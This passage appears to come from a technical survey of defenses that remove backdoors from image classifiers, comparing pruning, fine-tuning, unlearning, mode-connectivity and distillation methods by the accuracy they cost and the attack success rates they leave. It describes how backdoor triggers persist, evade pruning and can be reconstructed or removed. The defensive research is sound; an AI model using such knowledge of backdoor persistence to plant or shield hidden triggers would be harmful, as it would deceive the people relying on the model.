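The results also depend on which layer is pruned. In a small network for handwritten digits, Wu and Wang pruned two neurons in the second convolutional layer, which cut the ASR from 99.99% to 0.43% and lowered accuracy by 0.30 points. When they pruned only the fully connected layer near the output, removing 150 of its 512 neurons, accuracy fell by 6.86 points and the ASR was still 4.42%. They suspect that the neurons for a simple trigger tend to be in the early layers. If so, Fine-Pruning is poorly suited to removing such triggers, since it prunes only the last convolutional layer.

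### Pruning without any images

A small patch can only change the output if some part of the network reacts strongly to a small change in the picture. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) looks for channels that react this way, using only the network's weights. The Lipschitz constant of a channel is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in the input that caused it. Each layer can stretch a change by at most a certain factor, called its spectral norm. The Lipschitz constant is hard to compute exactly, but multiplying the channel's own factor by those of all earlier layers gives a simple upper bound.

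Channels in the same layer share the earlier factors, so the defender only has to compare their own. If μ is the average of these in a layer and s their standard deviation, the method prunes every channel whose factor exceeds

μ + u · s

For example, with an average of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.2 and u = 3, the method removes all channels above 1.6. Zheng and colleagues used u = 3 on CIFAR-10 and u = 5 on Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.67 points on CIFAR-10, with the attack success rate down to 2.81%, and by 1.04 points on Tiny ImageNet, with the attack success rate down to 1.89%.

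Lowering u prunes more channels, so varying it shows how pruning affects accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). On CIFAR-10, ASR dropped quickly to nearly zero as u fell, while accuracy dropped only at much lower values of u. For the Blended attack, any value between 3 and 5 worked about equally well. The two drops were closest together for the clean-label attack, possibly because its channels stood out less from the rest. The best value also depends on the network. It was about 9 for VGG-16, an older 16-layer design, and that value did not work for the other networks.

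A defender without clean images cannot check whether the chosen u suits the network. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, reran the method on PreAct-ResNet18 networks, and it often failed. On a traffic sign classifier with a WaNet backdoor, accuracy fell from 97.74% to 7.16% while the ASR rose to 100%. On Tiny ImageNet with BadNets, accuracy fell by only 0.29 points, but the ASR was still 100%, so the small loss reflects a failure to remove the backdoor. Lin and colleagues suggest that the method may not fit this network, because the method computes its bound only where a convolution is paired with a normalisation layer.

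### Finding neurons by unlearning

Another group of methods alters the network to reveal its backdoor. In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023), the defender first trains the network to misclassify the clean images. This step, called unlearning, damages the ordinary task but largely preserves the backdoor. The unlearned network then tends to output the attacker's target class for every clean image. Next, the defender learns a mask that recovers accuracy on the same images and uses it to choose which filters to prune.

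Lin and colleagues studied how the weights change during this unlearning. They compared it with unlearning on triggered images, which a defender normally does not have, and found that largely the same neurons changed most in both. A defender can therefore rank neurons by how much they change on clean images alone. The score of neuron k is the total change in its weights,

NWC(k) = Σᵢ |θᵢ after unlearning − θᵢ before unlearning|

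where θᵢ are the neuron's individual weights. A neuron whose three weights go from 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 to 0.9, −0.1 and 0.1 scores 0.5.

The repair starts again from the original backdoored network. It pools the weights of the 15% of neurons with the highest scores, sets to zero the 70% of those weights that changed most, and keeps the rest. The network is then fine-tuned on the clean set, with a penalty on large gradients that is meant to stop the backdoor from coming back.

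Lin and colleagues measured the accuracy left when the ASR first fell to 0.05% or lower, both for whole-neuron removal and for their own version, which zeroes only selected weights. Two of the four attacks are new here. LF builds its trigger from low-frequency patterns, and SSBA hides a different faint trigger in each image.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy before | Whole neurons zeroed | Selected weights zeroed | Then fine-tuned | Final ASR |
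|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32% | 69.53% | 80.94% | 90.72% | 1.37% |
| Blended | 93.47% | 76.13% | 82.72% | 91.61% | 2.61% |
| LF | 93.19% | 76.41% | 82.42% | 91.20% | 2.64% |
| SSBA | 92.88% | 74.55% | 83.10% | 91.57% | 1.66% |

Removing whole neurons lowered accuracy by 17 to 22 points, and zeroing selected weights lowered it by 10 to 11. After fine-tuning, the loss was between 0.6 and 2.0 points. A published loss of one or two points for a method of this kind can therefore leave out a much larger loss from pruning, most of which fine-tuning recovered. Plain fine-tuning recovered about as much accuracy, but the attack success rate rose back to between 1.7% and 7.6%.

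The accuracy losses before fine-tuning are somewhat exaggerated. A limit of 0.05% is well below the roughly 0.7% expected of a classifier with no backdoor, so the defender has to prune more than is needed to remove the backdoor.

### Neurons that serve both tasks

Even a perfect ranking cannot separate neurons that do both jobs. To see how common they are, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, switched off filters one at a time in backdoored ResNet-18 networks. For each filter they recorded two changes:

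- how much the loss on clean images rose
- how much the loss on triggered images rose, counting the attacker's target class as the right answer

The experiments covered six attacks and both early and late layers. Some filters mattered only for the backdoor, some only for clean images, and some could be removed with little effect on either. Removing others, called hybrid filters, increased the loss on both the backdoor task and clean images. A defender who keeps the hybrid filters to avoid harming the ordinary task therefore leaves part of the backdoor in place.

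Li, Jiang and Yi assume that some weights in a hybrid filter serve the backdoor and others serve the ordinary task. The results of Lin and colleagues fit this assumption, since zeroing selected weights lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points less than zeroing whole neurons. If the assumption is right, part of the accuracy lost in pruning comes from removing whole neurons or filters instead of only the weights that serve the backdoor. Even so, it may not be possible to separate the weights in every shared neuron. Liu and colleagues point out that a backdoor can also depend on how strongly a neuron fires, in which case the same weights may serve both tasks.

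Pruning did very little against the clean-label attack in *Temporal Poisoning* (July 2026), which targets spiking networks, whose neurons send brief pulses over time. The trigger changes only the timing of the input. The experiment covered two types of network on three datasets. The defender ranked the neurons in the last layer before the output stage by their firing rate on 2,000 clean samples, then removed them in batches of about 1%, starting with the least active, until accuracy had fallen by four points. At that point, the attack success rate was unchanged in three of the six cases. It had fallen by 12, 25 and 28 points in the others, but the two larger drops varied so much between training runs that they may be due to chance.

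*Temporal Poisoning* attributes this to shared neurons, which would leave no dormant ones to remove. That is plausible, but the pruning result does not prove it, because the defender pruned only one layer and the backdoor may have been in another, as in Wu and Wang's digit network. The experiment also left out fine-tuning, which *Temporal Poisoning* predicts would restore accuracy without removing the backdoor. However, when Liu and colleagues tested their pruning-aware attack, in which the backdoor shared its neurons with the ordinary task, fine-tuning alone cut the ASR from 99.8% to zero in the face network, but only from 78% to 52% in the speech network. The outcome for spiking networks is therefore hard to predict.

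### When the loss is a setting

The researchers chose the four-point limit on accuracy loss in the spiking networks in advance. Had they allowed two points, they would have reported a loss of about two. The same is true of any method that prunes until accuracy has dropped by a fixed amount. The defender has little choice, because clean accuracy is the only quantity they can measure, but the resulting loss doesn't show how much accuracy had to be lost to remove the backdoor.

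Studies set different limits on how much accuracy pruning may remove. In BackdoorBench, Wu, Chen and colleagues let Fine-Pruning and ANP reduce accuracy by up to 10% of its starting value when choosing how much to prune. Because the limit is relative, a network that starts at 93% may fall to 83.7%, a loss of 9.3 points, while one that starts at 56% on Tiny ImageNet may lose only 5.6 points.

Some published losses are close to this limit. Lin and colleagues tested ANP on Tiny ImageNet with BackdoorBench's recommended settings. It lowered accuracy by 5.68 percentage points against BadNets and 5.52 against the Trojan attack, whose trigger is designed to excite chosen neurons. These losses are 10.1% and 9.9% of the starting accuracies. The limit probably determined both figures. With a stricter limit, ANP might have removed the backdoor with a smaller loss of accuracy, or failed to remove it.

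With Fine-Pruning, the limit is harder to see because fine-tuning afterwards recovers some of the accuracy lost to pruning. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues measured a final accuracy loss of only 0.01 points, but 57.13% of attacks still succeeded. On average, Fine-Pruning lowered accuracy on this dataset by 3.21 points in tests by Zheng and colleagues and by 2.00 points in tests by Wu and Wang, but raised it by 0.50 points in tests by Lin and colleagues. All three groups used 18-layer residual networks, but their attacks, clean sets and pruning settings differed.

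Experimenters can also set a baseline's accuracy by hand. When Li, Lyu and colleagues tested NAD, they adjusted how much Fine-Pruning removed until its clean accuracy matched NAD's. This is a sensible way to compare attack success rates, since neither method can lower its rate by sacrificing more accuracy. But because the experimenters chose Fine-Pruning's accuracy, the match is no evidence that the two methods lose the same amount of accuracy.

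## Fine-tuning and unlearning experiments: accuracy lost as weights are retrained

Unlike pruning, fine-tuning and unlearning can change any weight in the network. They adjust millions of weights using only a few hundred or a few thousand clean images, and the accuracy lost depends on how far the weights move and what the training penalises.

### Plain fine-tuning

The pruning experiments showed that fine-tuning on clean images barely changes weights that respond only to the trigger, but can weaken a backdoor that shares its weights with the ordinary task. Fine-tuning changes those shared weights, and the training data contains no triggered images to restore the lost response.

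The learning rate sets how much each update changes the weights. Larger updates move the weights further from their backdoored values, which weakens the backdoor more. But they also disturb what the network learned from the full training set, and the network cannot relearn all of that from a small clean set.

In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested fine-tuning against four attacks on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, using poisoning ratios from 0.5% to 20% and three learning rates between 0.01 and 0.03. They also tested linear probing, which retrains only the last layer. At ratios of 10% and above, both methods removed the backdoors, and linear probing brought the attack success rate below 5% while losing at most 2.5 points of accuracy. At low ratios, both failed. Raising the learning rate helped slightly against the Blended attack,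 but Min and colleagues considered the resulting loss of accuracy unacceptable.

Poisoning fewer images can thus make a backdoor harder to remove. This is probably because of the features, the values that the earlier layers pass to the last one. At a poisoning ratio of 10%, triggered images had features clearly different from those of real airplanes, the target class, but at 1% the two groups overlapped. If a triggered image of a frog has features like those of an airplane, changing only the last layer cannot correct the frog without also misclassifying airplanes.

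Min and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing ways of forcing the features to change. The table gives averages over four attacks at ratios of 1% and 0.5%.

| Layers retrained | Clean accuracy | Accuracy cost | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.68% | – | 90% |
| Last layer only | 94.35% | 0.33 | 91% |
| All layers | 92.61% | 2.07 | 74% |
| All layers, after resetting the last to random weights | 93.64% | 1.04 | 53% |
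| All except the last, which keeps random weights | 91.81% | 2.87 | 15% |

Plain fine-tuning of all layers lowered accuracy by two points and left about three-quarters of the attacks working, so most of that loss brought no protection. Resetting the last layer before fine-tuning halved the accuracy loss and removed more of the backdoor. Freezing the last layer at random values removed far more, because the earlier layers had to change their features to fit it, but it also lowered accuracy the most.

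### Feature shift tuning

Min and colleagues' own method, feature shift tuning, also resets the last layer, but then trains every layer while pushing the last one away from its old weights. It minimises

L + α · ⟨w, w₀⟩, with the length of w fixed at the length of w₀

where L is the average loss on the clean set, w the last layer's current weights and w₀ its weights in the backdoored network. L protects accuracy. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ is large when the two sets of weights point the same way. If w₀ is (3, 4), for instance, it equals 25 for w = (3, 4), zero for (4, −3) and −25 for (−3, −4). Fixing the length stops the training from driving this term down simply by enlarging the weights. As the last layer turns away from its old direction, the earlier layers have to change their features to keep L low.

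With 1,000 clean images, the method lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.06% to 93.07% and the average attack success rate from 87.81% to 0.52%. These averages cover 19 combinations of attack and poisoning ratio, with no ratio above 5%. On GTSRB, accuracy fell by an average of 1.23 points, and the largest drop was 4.80 points, for BadNets.

On Tiny ImageNet, the researchers used a Swin Transformer, a larger pre-trained network, and 5,000 clean images. Accuracy fell 5.55 points, from 85.22% to 79.67%. Resetting the last layer and fine-tuning without the extra term lost 4.84 points. Methods that failed to remove the backdoor lost nearly as much accuracy. For example, the sharpness-aware fine-tuning of Zhu and colleagues lost 3.97 points and left an average ASR of 58%. Most of the accuracy loss on this network therefore seems to come from retraining it on so few images.

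A later test did not reproduce the good results on CIFAR-10. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) ran feature shift tuning with the same α against six attacks at a poisoning ratio of 10%. Accuracy fell by 0.29 points, but the average attack success rate (ASR) was still 39.93%, and BadNets succeeded every time. On GTSRB, accuracy fell by 4.55 points and the ASR was 35.53%. The two studies used different triggers and trained their networks differently, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

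### A path between two networks

Two networks of the same design, trained separately, often have a curve of equally accurate networks between them. Researchers call this mode connectivity. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, used it to repair backdoored networks. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights of two backdoored networks, each point on the curve is a network with weights

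φ(t) = (1 − t)² w₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² w₂

where t runs from 0 to 1 and θ is a third set of weights that bends the curve. At t = 0.1, the network is 0.81w₁ + 0.18θ + 0.01w₂. The defender trains θ by repeatedly picking a random t and reducing the loss of that network on clean images:

min over θ of the average of L(φ(t)) over all t between 0 and 1

The training objective is designed only to preserve accuracy and has no term that targets the backdoor. As in plain fine-tuning, the backdoor fades because the training does nothing to preserve it. Random changes to the weights do not make it fade. When Zhao and colleagues made 1,000 copies of a backdoored network, each with random noise added to the weights, the copies had low accuracy and a high attack success rate (ASR).

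One experiment on CIFAR-10 started with two backdoored VGG networks, which had accuracies of 85% and 87%, and used 2,500 clean images to train a path between their weights. The network at t = 0.1, a tenth of the way along the path, had 88% accuracy, the same as a network that had never been attacked, and an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.1%. Plain fine-tuning on the same images gave 84% accuracy and an ASR of 1.5%. With only 50 images, the path method's accuracy fell to 63%.

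A defender rarely has two backdoored copies of a network, so Zhao and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the one available and connecting the original to the fine-tuned copy by a path. The defender must also choose t, the position along that path, without knowing the attack success rate. In the CIFAR-10 tests, most points between 0.1 and 0.9 resisted the attack, so a rough choice of t was enough to remove the backdoor. Accuracy depends more on t, since in tests on networks without a backdoor it was usually lowest near the middle of the path.

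### Training against the worst perturbation

Unlearning methods try to imitate the trigger and then train the network to ignore the imitation. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, proposed I-BAU, which solves

min over θ of { max over δ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) }, with the length of δ at most C

Here θ are the network's weights, xᵢ the n clean images, yᵢ their true labels, and δ one pattern that the method adds to every image. The algorithm repeats two steps:

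1. Start from δ = 0 and adjust the pattern so that it raises the average loss on the clean images.
2. Change the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, taking into account that a different network would have a different worst pattern.

The objective has no separate term for unperturbed images. Accuracy on them depends on the true labels yᵢ and on including δ = 0 among the permitted patterns, which ensures that the worst-case loss is never lower than the ordinary loss. This only sets an upper limit on the ordinary loss, which can still rise while the worst-case loss falls. For example, if the ordinary loss is 0.2 and the worst pattern raises it to 1.5, a change of weights that lowers the worst-case loss to 0.8 but doubles the ordinary loss to 0.4 counts as an improvement.

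Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on a simplified VGG network with 5,000 clean images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 1.28 to 2.52 points for seven attacks with a single target class, and the ASR fell to between 3% and 18%. Accuracy fell more, from 86.38% to 80.34%, when the trigger made the network label each image as the next class on the list, and from 85.96% to 77.44% when one network had seven different triggers.

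These losses, like the accuracy limits in pruning, are partly chosen by the experimenters. The researchers reported each CIFAR-10 result at the point where I-BAU's accuracy had fallen about as far as that of the most effective competing method. This makes the ASRs comparable, but the results do not show the smallest accuracy loss at which I-BAU works. In Min and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, with a fifth as many clean images and lower poisoning ratios, I-BAU lost 2.80 points of accuracy on average and left an ASR of 21.35%.

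One response to such losses is to change fewer weights. *Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) freezes the backdoored network and trains one additional layer inside it to filter out the trigger. Unlike I-BAU's objective, its objective includes an explicit loss on unperturbed clean images. This loss has a coefficient of 1, and the two terms that target the backdoor have coefficients of 0.4 each.

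### Reconstructing the trigger's effect inside the network

I-BAU looks for a harmful pattern in the image. The method of Iwahana and colleagues looks for one in the latent representation, the list of numbers that reaches the last layer. If a defender had the trigger, they could measure how much it changes each of these numbers. The method estimates this change from clean images alone:

1. Run the clean images through the network and record the latent representation x̂ᵢ of each.
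2. For each class k, find the shortest vector sₖ that moves every clean image into class k when added to its representation.
3. Compare the lengths of these vectors. Take the class whose vector is unusually short as the attacker's target class, p.
4. Fine-tune the network so that it still classifies the images correctly after the addition of sₚ.

In step 2, the shift must satisfy (wₖ − wⱼ) · (sₖ + x̂ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j, where wₖ and wⱼ are the last layer's weights for the two classes. For example, if an image scores 5 higher for frog than for airplane, the airplane shift must raise the airplane score by at least 5 relative to the frog score. For each pair of classes, the shift must be enough to close the largest such gap among the images.

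The target class should need a shorter shift vector because backdoor training brings its boundary closer to the other classes' images. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, the target class's vector was 2.35 standard deviations shorter than the average over the ten classes, and the next shortest was 0.44 standard deviations below average. In a network without a backdoor, the shortest vector was 1.48 standard deviations below average, which did not reach the detection threshold of 2.

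Step 4 minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ [ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + β · L(g(x̂ᵢ + sₚ), yᵢ) ]

where g is the last layer. The left-hand term protects accuracy on ordinary images, and the right-hand term removes the backdoor. A larger β lowers both the ASR and the accuracy.

The main experiments used six attacks at a poisoning ratio of 10%, with 50 passes over a 5% clean set. One attack, LIRA, trains a generator to produce faint triggers.

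| Dataset and network | Accuracy before | After | Average cost | ASR before → after | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.73% | 92.24% | 1.49 | 99.71% → 2.43% | 1.99 (Trojan) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 92.20% | 89.40% | 2.80 | 99.54% → 1.73% | 3.11 (input-aware) |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.23% | 93.94% | 0.29 | 98.95% → 2.39% | 1.18 (LIRA) |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 62.16% | 58.88% | 3.28 | 99.82% → 0.41% | 5.65 (BadNets) |

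Although the average ASR on CIFAR-10 was low, BadNets still succeeded on 10.88% of images. Average accuracy fell most, from 94.23% to 70.17%, when the clean set was reduced to 1% of the GTSRB training data, or about nine images per class.

When Iwahana and colleagues skipped step 3, which identifies the target class, and trained against the vectors of randomly chosen classes, accuracy was another 1.62 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 5.07 points lower on Tiny ImageNet. The ASR was also somewhat higher. At least on these two datasets, training the network to resist shifts towards every class therefore reduces accuracy more than training it to resist only shifts towards the target class. On GTSRB the difference in accuracy was only 0.04 points.

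With the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, sharpness-aware fine-tuning lost less accuracy than Iwahana and colleagues' method, only 0.87 points, and left a slightly lower ASR, 2.02%. With the ResNet-50, sharpness-aware fine-tuning has the higher accuracy in their table, 90.25% against 89.40%, although they write that their method beat every competitor on both accuracy and ASR. Their method did leave a lower ASR, 1.73% against 6.46%.

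A defender may also find it hard to reproduce these results. The researchers chose β separately for each dataset (0.5 for CIFAR-10, 2.0 for GTSRB and 0.1 for Tiny ImageNet) after seeing how it affected the ASR, which a defender without the trigger cannot measure. A cautious defender who set β to 2.0 for every dataset would lose considerably more accuracy on Tiny ImageNet.

### Logit-Margin Repulsion

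In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026, Yang, Xu and colleagues describe a method that they say maintains or even slightly improves accuracy. It works on the logits, the scores a network gives each class before picking the highest. A trigger raises the target class's logit above all others. If that logit starts far enough behind the highest, the same rise no longer changes the result.

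The method first trains a copy of the network to misclassify clean images, as in the unlearning methods described above. It takes the class that the copy then favours most as the target class, c. The repair has two phases. The first minimises the sum of three losses, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.25:

- Ordinary classification loss on clean images, leaving out images of class c.
- max(0, z_c − z_best + 3), also leaving out images of class c, where z_c is the logit of class c and z_best the highest logit among the other classes.
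- max(0, z_wrong − z_true + 0.5), where z_true is the logit of the correct class and z_wrong the highest logit among the incorrect ones.

The middle loss targets the backdoor. If the network gives an image of a frog a score of 6 for frog and 4 for airplane, frog leads by 2 and the penalty is 4 − 6 + 3 = 1. The penalty is zero once the lead reaches 3. The other two losses mainly protect accuracy on classes other than c. The first phase may continue until the network recognises class c no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, a fall from 95% to 10% in one of the ten classes would lower overall accuracy by 8.5 points.

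The second phase is meant to restore accuracy on that class. The defender switches off the inputs to the last layer whose weights for class c changed most during the first phase, so that fine-tuning cannot reconnect the backdoor through them. Fine-tuning then continues with the ordinary loss on all the clean images, including those of class c.

Yang and colleagues tested nine conventional attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a 1% clean set. On average, accuracy fell from 95.55% to 95.03%, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 96.80% to 0.53%. The Trojan attack had the largest accuracy drop, 2.22 points, from 96.67% to 94.45%. In the same tests, I-BAU reduced accuracy by 5.39 points and left an ASR of 15.94%.

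They also varied the margin in the middle loss, using BadNets, a low learning rate and no third loss. Raising the margin from 1 to 10 cut the ASR from 69.57% to 4.84%, while accuracy stayed between 96.2% and 96.4%. Accuracy was more sensitive to the weight on the middle loss, ranging from 83.7% to 94.4% as the weight varied between 0.5 and 3, although the ASR never rose above 0.36%. A defender can detect such a drop in accuracy by testing the network on held-out clean images.

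On ImageNet with a ResNet-34, average accuracy over seven attacks fell from 82.50% to 82.26%, and the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 94.18% to 0.68%. Accuracy fell most for BadNets, by 1.67 points. The test set was probably much smaller than the full ImageNet test set. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/1,200 and the ASRs multiples of 1/1,100, which fits 12 classes with 100 test images each. With 1,200 test images, the average loss of 0.24 points is about three images per network.

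The study also covered conditional backdoors, which stay inactive until someone compresses the network. Two of these activate when the user stores the weights at lower precision, and one when the user prunes half the network. Average accuracy over the three was 89.03% both before and after the repair, because a gain of 2.34 points in the pruned network offset losses of 0.47 and 1.88 points in the other two. Pruning had lowered that network's accuracy from 90.93% to 81.74%, and the repair raised it to only 84.08%. The repair also reduced its attack success rate from 99.99% to 1.54%.

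### Why accuracy sometimes rises

Some gains in accuracy only undo damage from the attack, as with the clean-label network described earlier. On CIFAR-10, Logit-Margin Repulsion raised accuracy for only two of the nine conventional attacks, WaNet (from 93.10% to 95.50%) and LIRA (from 92.87% to 94.26%). These two networks had started about two to four points below the others. Excluding them raises the average loss in accuracy from 0.52 points to 1.21. Feature shift tuning likewise raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 only against WaNet, whose networks started at about 91%, while most others started above 94%.

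In Iwahana and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, by contrast, the WaNet and LIRA networks started with accuracies of 93.41% and 94.29%, similar to the other networks. Repair lowered these by 1.02 and 1.49 points, respectively. The repair method was different, but these results suggest that the gains elsewhere came from low starting accuracy.

Extra training can also help a network that still has room to improve, especially when the clean images are new to it. Zhao, Zeng and Yang and their colleagues all used clean images from outside the training set. Zeng and colleagues used 5,000 and attribute the higher accuracy on GTSRB to these new images. Yang and colleagues used 1% on CIFAR-10, which is 100 or 500 images depending on which total they meant. They appear to have measured accuracy on all 10,000 test images, including the ones used for the repair. Even if the network memorised all 500,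 this would add only about 0.2 points, too little to explain the gains for WaNet and LIRA.

A fairer test compares the repaired network with one that was trained further on the same clean images but kept most of its backdoor. Three of the studies make this comparison. In the table, numbers with a plus or minus sign are changes from the backdoored network's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Repair | Comparison | ASR after comparison | Repair's cost relative to comparison |
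|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU, GTSRB, eight attacks | +1.31 | +1.80 (Fine-Pruning) | 63% | 0.49 |
| Latent-change reconstruction, GTSRB, six attacks | −0.29 | +0.60 (Fine-Pruning) | 65% | 0.89 |
| Logit-Margin Repulsion, CIFAR-10, BadNets | +0.47 | +0.59 (plain fine-tuning) | 93% | 0.12 |

In all three cases, accuracy rose more when most of the backdoor survived. The gains therefore came from the extra training, and the repairs reduced them. Fine-Pruning is an imperfect comparison because it also removes neurons and weakens some of the backdoors. But with BadNets on GTSRB, Iwahana and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning raised accuracy from 95.08% to 95.31% while the attack still succeeded every time.

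Further training does not improve every network's accuracy. Yang and colleagues also repaired a vision transformer that started from its developers' fully trained weights and was 94.33% accurate after the attack. Plain fine-tuning lowered its accuracy to 90.75% and left an ASR of 93.09%. Logit-Margin Repulsion left an ASR of 0.91% and an accuracy of 92.58%, which is 1.75 points lower than before the repair but 1.83 points higher than with plain fine-tuning.

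## Distillation experiments: how the teacher's architecture changes the loss

Plain fine-tuning trains the network only on the correct labels of a few thousand clean images, while distillation also trains it to imitate a teacher. A good teacher can limit the accuracy loss by keeping the student close to features that work, but the student also picks up a poor teacher's mistakes, which can increase the loss. The clean set is too small to train a good classifier from random weights, so the best teacher available is often a repaired copy of the backdoored network.

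### Neural attention distillation

Li and colleagues introduced neural attention distillation (NAD) in 2021. The method has four steps:

1. Copy the backdoored network and fine-tune the copy on the clean set for ten passes. This copy is the fine-tuned teacher, and its weights stay fixed from here on.
2. Use the original backdoored network as the student, and run the same clean images through both networks.
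3. Compute an attention map at three depths in each network and measure how far the student's maps differ from the teacher's.
4. Change the student's weights to reduce both its classification loss and the difference between the maps.

An attention map shows where in the picture a layer responds most strongly. The layer's output consists of many channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per location. NAD squares these numbers and adds them up over the channels:

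A(F) = Σᵢ |Fᵢ|²

where Fᵢ is the grid of channel i. Suppose a layer has three channels and only two locations. At the left location the three numbers are 2, 2 and 1, and at the right location they are 5, 0 and 0. Both add up to 5, but the squares add up to 9 and 25. Squaring therefore emphasises places where a single channel fires strongly.

The method then divides each map by its length, so that only the pattern counts and not its overall strength. With T for the teacher's map at one depth and S for the student's, the distance between them is

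d = ‖ T/‖T‖ − S/‖S‖ ‖

and the student minimises

L + β · (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

where L is the classification loss on the clean set and β sets how strongly the student must imitate the teacher. In the example, the student's map (9, 25) becomes (0.34, 0.94). If the teacher's map is (9, 1), it becomes (0.99, 0.11), and the distance between the two is about 1.06.

Li and colleagues explain the effect on the backdoor by arguing that fine-tuning has already weakened the teacher's response to the trigger, and that a map that adds up all the channels includes the backdoor neurons. Imitating the teacher's maps can therefore change those neurons even when clean images hardly activate them. This explanation can't cover a neuron that stays at exactly zero on clean images, because neither its square nor a tiny change in its activity adds anything to the map.

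The main tests used a WRN-16-1 and a 5% clean set. Five of the six attacks were tested on CIFAR-10. The sixth, Refool, which uses natural reflections as triggers, was tested on GTSRB.

| Attack | Accuracy before | After fine-tuning | After NAD | Cost of NAD | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 85.65% | 81.22% | 81.17% | 4.48 | 17.18% | 4.77% |
| Trojan | 81.24% | 77.88% | 79.16% | 2.08 | 71.76% | 19.63% |
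| Blended | 84.95% | 81.22% | 81.68% | 3.27 | 36.60% | 4.04% |
| Clean-label | 82.43% | 81.73% | 80.34% | 2.09 | 75.08% | 9.18% |
| SIG | 84.36% | 81.28% | 81.95% | 2.41 | 9.18% | 2.52% |
| Refool | 82.38% | 80.34% | 80.73% | 1.65 | 14.38% | 3.18% |
| Average | 83.50% | 80.61% | 80.84% | 2.66 | 37.36% | 7.22% |

NAD removed much more of the backdoor than plain fine-tuning did, for about the same loss of accuracy. Accuracy was 0.23 points higher on average with NAD, a small difference compared with the variation between tests. In another comparison by the same researchers, NAD left the BadNets network with 81.85% accuracy instead of 81.17%.

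Much of the accuracy loss seems to come from the retraining rather than from removing the backdoor. Li and colleagues also tried a version in which the student imitates the raw activity of each channel instead of the attention map. Accuracy fell by 2.99 points even though the BadNets attack remained almost intact, with an ASR of 98.44%. With attention maps, accuracy in the same test fell by 3.80 points and the ASR fell to 3.81%.

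The high initial learning rate of 0.1 is a likely reason. After one pass over the clean set, the BadNets student's accuracy dropped from 85.86% to 47.25%. It recovered to 77.91% after two passes, when the learning rate fell to 0.01, and to 81.12% after three. More training did not close the remaining gap. When Li and colleagues trained the student for 20 passes, it overfitted to the teacher, which still had part of the backdoor. They therefore recommend stopping once accuracy on held-out images no longer improves, at around the fifth pass.

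### The weight on imitation

A larger β removes more of the backdoor, but the student loses more accuracy. With β at 50,000, it lost more than half of its accuracy. At that weight, a difference of 0.0001 between two maps adds 5 to the loss, while a network that guesses at random among ten classes has a classification loss of about 2.3. The student can therefore reduce its total loss more by copying the teacher's maps than by classifying images correctly.

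Li and colleagues suggest raising β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level. A defender can do this without knowing the trigger, but the accuracy loss then depends on the level the defender accepts, as it does in pruning. In their own tests, Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack. A defender who does not know the attack would have to choose one value, and might lose more accuracy or leave more of the backdoor than the published averages indicate.

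### Relations between attention maps

NAD compares each of the student's maps only with the teacher's map at the same depth. Attention relation graph distillation (ARGD), which Xia and colleagues proposed in 2022, also compares how the maps at different depths relate to each other. It treats the maps as the nodes of a graph and joins every pair with an edge, whose value is the distance between the two maps. A WRN-16-1 has three maps and so three edges. The student minimises its classification loss plus three imitation losses:

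- The node loss is the distance between the teacher's and the student's maps at the same depth, as in NAD.
- The edge loss is the average squared difference between the teacher's edge values and the student's.
- The embedding loss compares every student map with every teacher map and gives more weight to pairs that a small learned function rates as closely related.

Xia and colleagues illustrate the edges with one BadNets image. In the fine-tuned teacher, the edge between the first and second maps had a value of 0.890, and the edge between the second and third 0.873. The corresponding values were 0.984 and 0.734 in a student trained with NAD, and 0.913 and 0.794 in one trained with ARGD, so the ARGD student was closer to the teacher on both edges.

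The researchers added the losses one at a time to see what each contributes, and averaged the results over six attacks on a WRN-16-1. The networks' average accuracy before the repair was 81.66%.

| Losses used | Accuracy after | Cost | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only (fine-tuning) | 79.31% | 2.35 | 6.29% |
| Plus node loss (equivalent to NAD) | 79.04% | 2.62 | 5.70% |
| Plus edge loss | 79.88% | 1.78 | 3.03% |
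| Plus embedding loss (full ARGD) | 80.38% | 1.28 | 2.41% |

The costs in this table are differences between the reported accuracies. In their main results table, Xia and colleagues print average changes of −2.29 points for NAD and −1.38 for ARGD, but the accuracies in that table give −2.62 and −1.28. ARGD's advantage over NAD is therefore 1.34 points, larger than the 0.91 points the printed changes imply.

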